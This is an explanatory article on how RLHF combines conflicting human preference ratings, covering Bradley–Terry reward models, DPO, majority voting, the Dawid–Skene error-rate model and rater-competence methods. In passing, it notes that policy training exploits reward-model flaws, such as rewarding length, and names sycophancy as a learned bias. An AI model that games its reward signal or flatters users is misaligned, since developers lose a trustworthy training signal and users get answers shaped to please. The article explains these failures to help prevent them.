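# Aggregating unreliable and adversarial human raters in preference data for AI training

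## How human comparisons train AI models, and how raters go wrong

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. With only that training, it is a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced the right name, then continued with text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore train the model further, partly using human opinion. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer people pick. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who compare the answers are raters (also called annotators, labelers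 or crowd workers), and the records of their choices are preference data.

Raters get tired, misread things, share prejudices, occasionally coordinate, and often want different things from an assistant. Their records conflict, and a developer has to combine them into one training signal. Statisticians faced this problem long before language models, and in 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without an answer key. Training a model to optimise hard against the combined signal is newer.

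AI models are now trained on human comparisons, judgments by other AI models, and automatic checks of mathematics and code. Lambert, whose book is current to November 2026, writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but that leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a model from the chip maker Nvidia, identifies its human data as Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset and a set of votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare models.

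### From a choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose GPT-4's answer. The record contains the question, both answers and the choice, but not the rater's reason. GPT-4's answer was more current, but it was also longer, more polite and more hedged, and a system trained on many such records can learn to favor any of those features.

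If several raters judged the pair, the developer pools their choices. The pooled records then train a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number: a score for an answer to a given question. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

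$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the data can only determine differences between scores.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs. If the reward model correctly scores A two points above B, a rater who picks A adds 0.13 to the loss, and a rater who picks B adds 2.13. A careless click on B therefore changes the model more than a correct click on A.

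The formula has no term for who did the judging. If 70 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. The gap is the same whether each rater has a 70% chance of choosing A, or 70 raters always choose A and 30 always choose B.

In the last step the language model writes answers to a stock of questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process finds answers that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Liu and colleagues write the objective as

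$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty slows the search for high scores without changing what counts as one. If raters lean slightly toward long answers, the reward model pays for length, and training goes looking for length. Nvidia's team, for one, adjusts rewards for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of good quality.

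Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but an answer's "score" is now how much more likely the model is to give it than the starting model was, times a constant $\beta$. DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run, but it doesn't protect against bad raters, because it puts the same choices into the same formula.

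### How many people see each pair

Preference datasets often have only one label per comparison. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI project, usually collected a single label for each comparison in order to cover more comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, did the same for cost reasons. It used about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *ResponseRank* (2025) had four labels for every pair and discarded three at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

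There is a case for collecting only one judgment per pair. Thirty thousand judgments can cover thirty thousand pairs once or ten thousand pairs three times, and the reward model does some averaging across similar pairs. But because no two raters judge the same pair, the data doesn't show where they would have disagreed.

Datasets with several raters per pair show how much disagreement a single label hides. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each judged by two crowd workers and two people with relevant expertise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters disagreed about the better answer in about 39% of the pairs, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of items.

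The most common remedy is to take the majority label, as MultiPref does for its official labels. With two raters in a group, however, half the votes are ties. When Jha tried several tie-breaking rules on the same data, the share of pairs on which the crowd and the experts chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

Nvidia did much more for HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It recruited over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions and assigned three to five of them to each pair of answers. Each rater gave a score from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or declared both answers invalid. The team dropped any pair that even one rater called invalid. For the rest, they kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than 2 points, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result.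 They released the pairs that came out at zero but didn't use them to train reward models. The dataset has 40,476 pairs and an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

If five people rate a pair 2, 2, 2, −3 and −3, these rules keep the three 2s, because they are the closest together, and drop the ratings of the two people who thought the other answer much better. The record then looks unanimous. Those two people may have been careless, or they may have been the only two who noticed a false claim. Wang and colleagues rightly credit the filtering for part of the high agreement, since the 0.89 was calculated on the data that remained afterward. They dropped high-disagreement pairs because they thought such a task was either too subjective or one where raters missed something important, but the filter treats these very different situations alike. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the predecessor, dropped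 about 10% of its samples under a similar rule and acknowledged that raters can differ because of individual preference.

Developers also remove raters, though even noisy labels carry some information. Stiennon and colleagues put 10–20% of each person's questions in a shared pool to measure agreement, and fired the lowest performers. But leaving out the labels of workers with lower agreement from the training data did not improve the reward model, and generally made it less accurate.

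### Majority vote, and where it stops working

The case for asking several people rests on an old piece of probability, Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each pair has one correct answer, five raters each find it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

Twenty-five such raters reach about 98%. Nobody has become more skilled. The errors point in different directions and cancel.

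Every assumption in the previous paragraph matters. If five raters copy one another, their accuracy stays at 70%, because the copied answers add no information. If something about the item misleads most people, so that each rater is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 32% of the time with five raters and only 15% with twenty-five, and adding raters makes the wrong answer look better established.

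Real raters fall somewhere between judging independently and copying one another. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time. Independent errors would have given about 81%. Shared mistakes could explain the four-point gap, but so could differences in difficulty between items. If raters are right 95% of the time on half the items and 49% on the other half, the average is still 72%, but a majority of three reaches only 74% even without copying. The researchers were also an unreliable standard, since they agreed with each other only 73% of the time. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether discussion corrected mistakes or just led people to adopt the same view.

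### Four reasons raters conflict

Random errors, such as misreading an answer, clicking the wrong button, or wavering on a close call, are relatively easy to handle. Using more raters helps, as does giving less weight to careless ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes treating a rater's own inconsistency as a sign that a recorded preference may not be valid, a check that needs no second rater.

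Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two common forms: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent wrong answers to less fluent right ones. Lambert adds sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, and notes that developers usually don't think to cover such biases in their instructions. Pay and training can also create them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one contractor mostly gave strong verdicts, while raters from another clustered near "about equal". Wang and colleagues suspect the contractors' training caused the difference, though easier questions could also explain it. Because shared bias produces agreement, checks that look for conflict miss it, and a rater who resists the bias looks unreliable.

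Collusion means raters coordinating their answers, including one person who runs several accounts. If two of the five raters from before always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest raters are right, which happens 34% of the time. With a third colluder, the majority is always wrong. Rules that reward agreement make this worse. A rule that keeps the three closest ratings out of five would keep those of the three colluders. Raters can also influence each other without bad intent. OpenAI's summarization raters discussed hard comparisons in a shared chat room, which helps consistency but makes their answers less independent. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that raters may also answer strategically if they think certain patterns will benefit them, which a single rater can do alone.

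Informative disagreement occurs when raters make no mistake but differ in their values, needs or reading of the question. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work on language data going back to 2015 that treats such disagreement as information about the people or the text. If 60% of users want brevity and 40% want detail, a majority vote will choose brevity more reliably as the panel grows, and the result will not record the minority's preference. Community Notes, the crowd fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement across viewpoints instead of a simple majority.

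These causes can look identical from the labels alone. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a hate-speech dataset with three raters per post, and acknowledges that a 2–1 split may reflect a real difference in where people draw the line or one person misreading the post. Larger panels help less than one might hope. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowd workers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. This may reflect a real difference between the two groups, but four independent raters of equal skill, each right about 82% of the time, would produce such splits about as often by chance, ignoring ties.

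### What a rater is for

Whether a conflict between ratings is an error depends on the rater's role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate.

Under *extension*, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case. The correct answer is what the designers would have said, so the designers may test raters on gold questions, whose answers they already know, and may overrule any label they dislike. Coyne places InstructGPT mostly in this category. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", and according to Coyne they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when hiring raters.

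Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers something the designers could not settle alone. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is right, in which case expertise counts and the jury theorem applies. It may also be what a community thinks, such as whether an expression is offensive. The correct answer is then a proportion, and two raters who disagree can both provide good data, like two people in an opinion poll. Coyne reads the early Anthropic work by Bai and colleagues (2022) as evidence-gathering, since the researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

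Under *authority*, the raters' choice counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", a randomly chosen, representative group whose verdict settles the matter, provided the developer has agreed to be bound by it. Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on a contested political question. No prior answer exists for the verdict to match, so a rater in the minority has not made a mistake.

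| Role | Whom to recruit | Is there a correct answer to recover? | What conflict means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, the designers' own view | Error |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Error by somebody |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Yes, but it is a proportion | Often the thing to measure |
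| Authority | A random, representative group | No | A divided vote |

A statistical method that infers a hidden correct label and scores each rater by closeness to it is suitable when raters extend the developers' own judgment or provide evidence about facts. When raters instead have the authority to decide how the model should behave, the "reliability" score measures how close each person is to the majority, and giving low scorers less weight reduces their say in the result. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected rankings from 3,603 people in five countries, who were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". An outlier filter like the one used for HelpSteer3-Preference would remove much of the variation in preferences that this dataset was meant to capture.

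Most projects do not specify which role they want raters to play, and some mix conflicting roles. Coyne gives the example of a developer who claims to consult the public but hires only raters who agree with the staff. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but that instruction did not specify whose idea of harmless they should use. Coyne suspects that such vagueness explains some of the low agreement between raters in the field. That seems plausible, though nobody has measured how much it explains.

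Coyne would use separate instructions, raters and pooling rules for accuracy, offensiveness, tone and so on. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone. Coyne replies that training a single reward model already sets those weights without anyone choosing them, which is true but leaves open who should choose.

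## The anaesthetists of 1979: estimating rater error without an answer key

Before an operation, an anaesthetist judges whether the patient is fit enough for a general anaesthetic. There is presumably a right answer, though no test supplies it, so in Coyne's terms the doctors are giving evidence about a fact. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied medical records in which several doctors graded the same patient and sometimes disagreed. Their method estimates how often each doctor errs, and in which direction, from the grades alone.

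*Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) reprints the data in full. Five anaesthetists independently read a standard form on each of 45 patients and graded the patient from 1 to 4. Anaesthetist 1 went through the forms three times, some weeks apart, so each patient has seven grades, for a total of 315. All seven grades match for only 16 patients. Patient 3, for example, got 1, 1 and 2 from anaesthetist 1, and 2, 1, 2 and 2 from the others.

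A majority vote would settle most of these cases, but it gives careless and careful doctors equal weight and can't correct for a doctor who habitually grades one step too high.

### The model

The Dawid–Skene model has two sets of unknowns. The class frequency $\pi_k$ is the share of patients whose true grade is $k$. The error rate $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that anaesthetist $j$ gives grade $l$ to a patient whose true grade is $k$. Each anaesthetist's error rates form a confusion matrix, with a row for each true grade and a column for each grade given. Each row sums to 1, and a perfect rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

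If patient $i$'s true grade were $k$, the chance of seeing that patient's whole set of grades would be a product of error rates, with one factor for each grade received. Nobody knows the true grade, so the model averages the product over all possible grades, weighted by how common each one is. Multiplying across patients gives the likelihood, the probability of the entire dataset:

$$L(\pi,\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j}\theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

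Here $y_{ij}$ is the grade that anaesthetist $j$ gave patient $i$. Fitting the model means finding the frequencies and error rates that maximize $L$. The user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, derives the same expression and notes that it matches the 1979 paper.

With four grades, the model has three free class frequencies and 12 free entries in each anaesthetist's matrix, so it estimates 63 numbers from 315 grades.

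### Two steps, repeated

If we knew the true grades, we could calculate the raters' error rates by counting their mistakes, and if we knew the error rates, we could use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true grade. We know neither, so the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess at the true grades, often the share of votes each label received, and alternates between the two calculations.

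The expectation step computes the probability that patient $i$ belongs to grade $k$, given the current error rates:

$$T_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{m}\pi_m\prod_j\theta^{(j)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}$$

The maximization step re-estimates the frequencies and error rates by counting, with each patient split across the grades in proportion to those probabilities:

$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ik},\qquad \theta^{(j)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_i T_{ik}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i T_{ik}}$$

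A patient with a 70% chance of being grade 2 adds 0.7 of a patient to every rater's grade-2 row.

A small case shows how the expectation step can overturn a majority. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be the better one. A rater with 90% accuracy picks A, and two raters with 60% accuracy pick B. Then

$$P(\text{A is better})=\frac{0.9\times0.4\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4\times0.4+0.1\times0.6\times0.6}=\frac{0.144}{0.180}=0.80$$

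*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule as a sum of logarithms of error rates. With two labels and equal error rates on both, the rule becomes a weighted vote in which a rater of accuracy $p$ has weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The 90% rater has weight 2.20 and each 60% rater has 0.41, so it takes six 60% raters to outvote the 90% rater. Someone who guesses has weight zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time has weight −2.20, which reverses their answers and makes them as useful as the 90% rater.

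Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a local maximum, meaning a fit that no small change improves. Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure" and, as Swartz and colleagues note, acknowledged this limit in their 1979 paper.

### What the grades reveal about the doctors

On the anaesthetists' data, the two steps converge on about 18 patients in grade 1, 19 in grade 2, five in grade 3 and three in grade 4. Counting each anaesthetist's grades within those groups gives the following rates of agreement with the inferred grade.

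| Anaesthetist | Grade 1 (18 patients) | Grade 2 (19) | Grade 3 (5) | Grade 4 (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (three readings) | 89% | 88% | 67% | 44% |
| 2 | 83% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 79% | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 94% | 84% | 80% | 67% |
| 5 | 100% | 74% | 80% | 67% |

Anaesthetists 2 and 3 each match the inferred grade for 35 of the 45 patients, so they have the same accuracy score, but their confusion matrices are quite different. Anaesthetist 2 tends to grade high, giving a 3 to six of the 19 patients in grade 2, but got every patient in grades 3 and 4 right. Anaesthetist 3 got every patient in grade 1 right, but only two of the eight in grades 3 and 4. A grade of 2 is therefore strong evidence that the patient does not belong in grade 3 if it comes from anaesthetist 2, but not if it comes from anaesthetist 3.

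The right-hand columns rest on very few patients, which makes their estimates unreliable. Patient 36 received grades of 4, 3 and 3 from anaesthetist 1, and 4, 3, 4 and 3 from the others. Four of the seven grades are 3s, but the maximum-likelihood fit puts the patient in grade 4 with a probability that rounds to 100%. Anaesthetists 1 and 2 never gave a 4 to anyone in inferred grade 3, so their estimated chance of doing so is zero. The fit multiplies the probabilities of the grades, so a single zero rules out grade 3. But these zeros arise partly because the fit has already put patient 36 in grade 4, and they would disappear if the patient were moved to grade 3.

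Swartz and colleagues call these near-certain probabilities unrealistic. They refitted the model with a mild prior assumption that anaesthetists are right about 83% of the time, giving it the weight of ten imaginary grades in each row of each matrix. For two patients, the answer depends as much on the statistician's assumptions as on the doctors' grades. Patient 36 moved to grade 3 with 96% probability. Patient 3, whom the 1979 method put in grade 2 with certainty, now had a 78% probability of being grade 2, and a different prior slightly favoured grade 1.

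A smaller model solves the problem of too many unknowns. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the general model often overfits small datasets and describes two simpler versions. One gives each rater a separate accuracy for each true label, and the other gives each rater a single accuracy. For the anaesthetists, a single accuracy each would mean five error parameters instead of 60, but the model would treat anaesthetists 2 and 3 as interchangeable.

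### What the model takes for granted

The likelihood multiplies the raters' error rates together, which is valid only if raters err independently once the true grade is fixed. If one anaesthetist overrates a grade-2 patient, that must not change the probability that another does too.

The repeated readings allow a rough check on whether one rater's errors are independent. If they were, anaesthetist 1's error rates imply that two or three of the eight patients in the top two grades should have got the same grade on all three readings, but six did. Patient 12 got a 2 each time from anaesthetist 1, while everyone else gave a 3 or a 4. Eight patients are too few to prove much, but the obvious explanation is that something on the form influenced the doctor the same way each time, even though the readings were weeks apart. It could also influence several readers the same way.

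Error rates must also be stable. The model has no easy or hard patients, and no rater who improves with practice or gets tired.

Raters must be right more often than wrong on the whole, because otherwise the labels can swap. With two labels, data from raters who are all 90% accurate would have exactly the same probability if every true label were reversed and the raters were all 10% accurate, so no amount of data can separate the two accounts. With four grades there are 24 such relabelings. Swartz and colleagues exclude the absurd ones by requiring that, whatever a patient's true grade, a rater is more likely to give it than any particular wrong one. For ordered grades they also offer a stricter rule, under which an error becomes less likely the further it is from the truth. Starting EM from vote shares has a similar effect in practice, since it ties each hidden label to whatever most raters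 call it. The model's hidden label is connected to the truth only by this assumption about the raters.

Finally, there must be enough raters. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, gives the count for yes-or-no questions. Two raters' votes fill a table with four cells, which gives three independent frequencies. With two raters, the model has five unknowns: one class frequency and two error rates for each rater. With three raters there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns, which can be enough to fit the model but leaves no extra frequencies to test whether the raters' errors are independent. Preference datasets with one label per pair contain no data on agreement between raters.

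Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage with extra assumptions. Spencer describes an analysis of 411 American trials for burglary and car theft in which both the judge and the jury gave a verdict. The analysts assumed that error rates were the same for both crimes and only the share of guilty defendants differed. They estimated the judges' chance of convicting an innocent person at 0.0%, with a standard error of 39.9 percentage points.

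### Later models

Online crowd work revived interest in the method in the 2000s, and later models relax its assumptions one at a time.

Whitehill and colleagues (2009) added item difficulty. In their model, which Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013), in *Crowd Labeling*, set out alongside its rivals, rater $j$ has a skill $r_j$, item $i$ has an easiness $\beta_i>0$, and

$$P(\text{rater } j \text{ is right on item } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-r_j\beta_i}}$$

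A rater with skill 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of easiness 1, and 62% of the time on an item of easiness 0.25. As items get harder, every rater's accuracy approaches 50%. It never falls below 50% for a rater with positive skill, though, so the model can't describe a question that misleads people, such as a choice between a fluent wrong answer and a clumsy right one. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) let items differ in other ways too, including how sharply they separate good raters from poor ones and how easy they are to guess. They argue that plain Dawid–Skene fails to reproduce the patterns found in real rating data.

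Hovy and colleagues (2013) were more concerned with people who click through tasks for the money. In their model, for each item, a rater either reports the true label or spams by drawing a label from a personal habit, such as always choosing the first option. Each rater has their own spamming probability. A confusion matrix with identical rows can describe the same behavior, but the spamming model needs fewer numbers.

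Raykar and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier on each item's features while estimating the raters' error rates. In the expectation step, the classifier's prediction for the item replaces the overall class frequency $\pi_k$. The labels on one item then help estimate the true labels of similar items, which is useful when each item has few labels. Ibrahim and colleagues report that methods that learn from labels and features together often perform better than those that estimate the true labels first. But if the raters' shared mistakes depend on a feature such as length, the classifier will learn to rely on that feature too.

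These ideas are still in use. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts the Dawid–Skene model to an AI system that reads tissue slides, giving each slide its own starting probability. The AI reader labels each slide once per view, and EM estimates its confusion matrix without seeing any correct answers. The researchers compared the estimates with the true confusions and found that EM had identified the main misreadings, such as heart tissue read as muscle. *AGORA* (2026), which covers ratings by AI judges, identifies a different limit. The Dawid–Skene model puts quality into separate classes, so when quality is really continuous, some error remains however many items there are.

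Whether these methods beat a plain majority vote depends on the data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, ran 17 methods, including majority vote and Dawid–Skene, on five real datasets and found that no method was consistently best. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite that comparison as evidence that models with confusion matrices typically outperform simpler ones. These claims are compatible, because a method that usually performs better can still do worse on a particular developer's dataset.

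Zheng and colleagues also give a worked example of a simpler method, called PM, which assigns each worker a single weight. Three workers judged whether pairs of product listings described the same item. Two of the six pairs were true matches. Majority vote tied on one of the matches and got the other wrong. PM began with equal weights, counted each worker's mistakes against the provisional answers (three, two and one), reweighted the workers, and repeated. It ended with weights of roughly 0, 0.29 and 16.09, and all six answers were correct.

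With those weights, worker 3 alone decides everything. The result also depends on the tie, which broke in worker 3's favour. If it had gone the other way, each worker would have had two mistakes and all three weights would have been zero, so the method would not have favoured any worker.

### When raters share an error

Suppose five raters compare many pairs of answers. Three always pick the longer answer, which is better in half of the pairs. The other two judge correctness with 90% accuracy each, and their errors are independent. The better answer and the longer answer are each equally likely to appear first or second. The developer sees only the votes and fits a Dawid–Skene model.

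In the true account, the hidden label is the better answer. The three length raters match it half the time, so each of their votes has probability ½, and together they contribute $3\ln\tfrac12=-2.08$ to the log-likelihood per pair. The two correctness raters agree with each other on 82% of pairs ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). Any particular agreeing pair of votes has probability $\tfrac12(0.81+0.01)=0.41$, and any particular disagreeing pair has probability $\tfrac12(0.09+0.09)=0.09$. On average they contribute

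$$0.82\ln 0.41+0.18\ln 0.09=-1.16$$

which brings the total to −3.24.

In the false account, the hidden label is the longer answer, so the three length raters are perfect. Their votes always agree, so the three votes together have probability ½ and contribute $\ln\tfrac12=-0.69$. The correctness raters match the longer answer half the time, as if by coin flip, and contribute $2\ln\tfrac12=-1.39$. The total is −2.08.

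The false account's log-likelihood is higher by 1.16 per pair. Over 100 pairs, that makes the observed votes about $10^{50}$ times more probable under the false account than under the true one, and collecting more pairs widens the gap. The true account fits badly because, under the independence assumption, the length raters' unanimity can only be treated as three separate coins that keep landing the same way.

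If EM starts from vote shares, it always settles on the longer answer, because that answer already has at least three of the five votes in every pair. It estimates that three raters are 100% accurate and two are 50% accurate, and its labels are right half the time. Majority vote would produce the same labels, but the model also gives each rater a reliability score. A developer who acted on those scores would dismiss the only two raters who were judging correctness.

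The false account still fits better when the biased raters are outnumbered. With two length raters and three correctness raters, it scores −2.77 against −2.96 for the true account. EM would find the true account here anyway, because it starts from vote shares, which are close to that account, and stops at the nearest peak, even though the false account's peak is higher.

A model could include two hidden traits instead of one. In the original example, it would reach −1.86 and correctly separate "longer" from "better". But the votes don't show which of the two traits the developer wanted, so somebody has to read some of the answers to find out.

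The same problem appears in real data in a milder form. Spencer collected cases in which researchers fitted a model of this kind and also had the correct answers. In one, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a D or an F, and their answers were checked against the registrar's records. Among graduates who did have such a grade, 26%, 59% and 25% failed to report it on the three questions. The model estimated these rates at 2%, 45% and 1%. Presumably, people who had forgotten a bad grade or preferred not to admit it answered the same way whatever the wording, and the model treated their consistent answers as accurate.

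The other case concerns three hearing tests given to 666 people. The tests wrongly flagged between 36% and 54% of people with normal hearing, while the model put the range at 13% to 31%. The model also estimated that 54% of the group had impaired hearing, when the true figure was 42%. Building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, Spencer shows that such models underestimate error under fairly general conditions. The hidden class is whatever best explains the pattern of agreement, and when it differs from the truth, the raters' errors look rarer than they are. A developer who relies on such a model will therefore probably overestimate how reliable the raters are.

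The same analysis applies to collusion. If the three length raters were instead one person running three accounts and voting at random, but identically on all three, every number in the example would stay the same.

The model treats differences in taste as errors. Suppose three raters always prefer the shorter answer and two always prefer the longer one. The best fit takes the shorter answer as correct, three raters as perfect, and two as wrong every time. Like the rater with 10% accuracy, those two have negative weight, so each vote they cast for a longer answer counts as evidence for the shorter one. A constraint like the one Swartz and colleagues use would instead hold the two at 50% accuracy and ignore their votes. Either way, the model cannot represent two legitimate tastes. Xu and Jurgens describe models in this family as assuming a single hidden label for each item and treating disagreement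 as noise around it.

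## Rater reliability models on preference data: two studies from 2026

The Dawid–Skene model treats each item separately, with its own hidden label. Comparisons carry more information than this model uses. If raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, then A is probably better than C, and a mistake on an easy comparison is stronger evidence that a rater is unreliable than a mistake on a close one. Two studies from 2026 estimate rater reliability from comparisons. One adds a rater's competence to the Bradley–Terry formula and tests it on photographs and reading passages. The other runs Dawid–Skene on AI preference data and trains language models on the labels it infers.

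### A competence for each rater

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each item a score $r$ and each rater $s$ a competence $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1. The chance that the rater prefers item $w$ to item $l$ is

$$P(w \succ l \mid s)=\sigma\big(\beta_s\,(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

A competence of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At 0 the rater chooses at random, as a spammer might. At −1 the rater prefers the worse item as consistently as a rater with competence 1 prefers the better one. If two items are 2 points apart, a rater with competence 1 picks the higher-scored one 88% of the time, compared with 73% for a rater with competence 0.5 and 12% for a rater with competence −1.

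Liu and colleagues describe such a multiplier as a common way to model differences between raters. Jin and colleagues used the same formula in their 2020 model, HBTL, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also combines Bradley–Terry with rater quality and an EM algorithm. Shejole and colleagues' main addition is BoRaEM, a faster way to fit the formula.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed an older rival, Crowd-BT. In their model a rater agrees with the true preference with probability $\eta_s$ and contradicts it otherwise:

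$$P(w \succ l \mid s)=\eta_s\,\sigma(r_w-r_l)+(1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(r_l-r_w)$$

Here a spammer has $\eta_s=0.5$ and a reversed rater has $\eta_s=0$.

The two formulas give different results for easy comparisons. At a gap of 2, a rater with $\beta=0.5$ and a rater with $\eta=0.8$ both pick the better item about 73% of the time. At a gap of 6, the first is right 95% of the time but the second only 80%, because accuracy under Crowd-BT cannot exceed $\eta$. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who misclick or stop paying attention, since they get easy items wrong too. BoRaEM's formula suits raters who perceive differences in quality only weakly, and a real crowd presumably contains both kinds.

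Crowd-BT can start without gold questions, although Shejole and colleagues write that it needs them. Chen and colleagues advise starting every rater at $\eta=1$ as long as the raters are on average better than spammers, and suggest gold questions only for crowds where bad raters are more common. In their own experiments, Shejole and colleagues started every Crowd-BT rater at 0.7 and used no gold questions.

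### How BoRaEM fits the scores and the competences

The formula multiplies two unknowns, so their best values are hard to find directly. BoRaEM uses Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which adds an auxiliary variable to each comparison. Given these variables, the log-likelihood is quadratic in the scores when the competences are fixed, and vice versa. The variables are only a mathematical convenience, unlike the hidden labels in Dawid–Skene.

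The expectation step computes the average value of each auxiliary variable, $\kappa_i$. This average is largest, at ¼, when the current estimates make both outcomes of a comparison equally likely, and it shrinks as they make the outcome more predictable.

The maximization step first holds the scores fixed and updates each rater's competence:

$$\beta_s=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

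where $d_i$ is the score of the item the rater chose minus the score of the item the rater rejected. Someone who mostly chooses higher-scored items gets a positive competence, and someone who mostly chooses lower-scored items gets a negative one. The algorithm then holds the competences fixed and solves a set of linear equations for the scores. A win counts for an item in proportion to the competence of the rater who awarded it, so a win from a reversed rater counts against it. The two updates alternate several times before the next expectation step.

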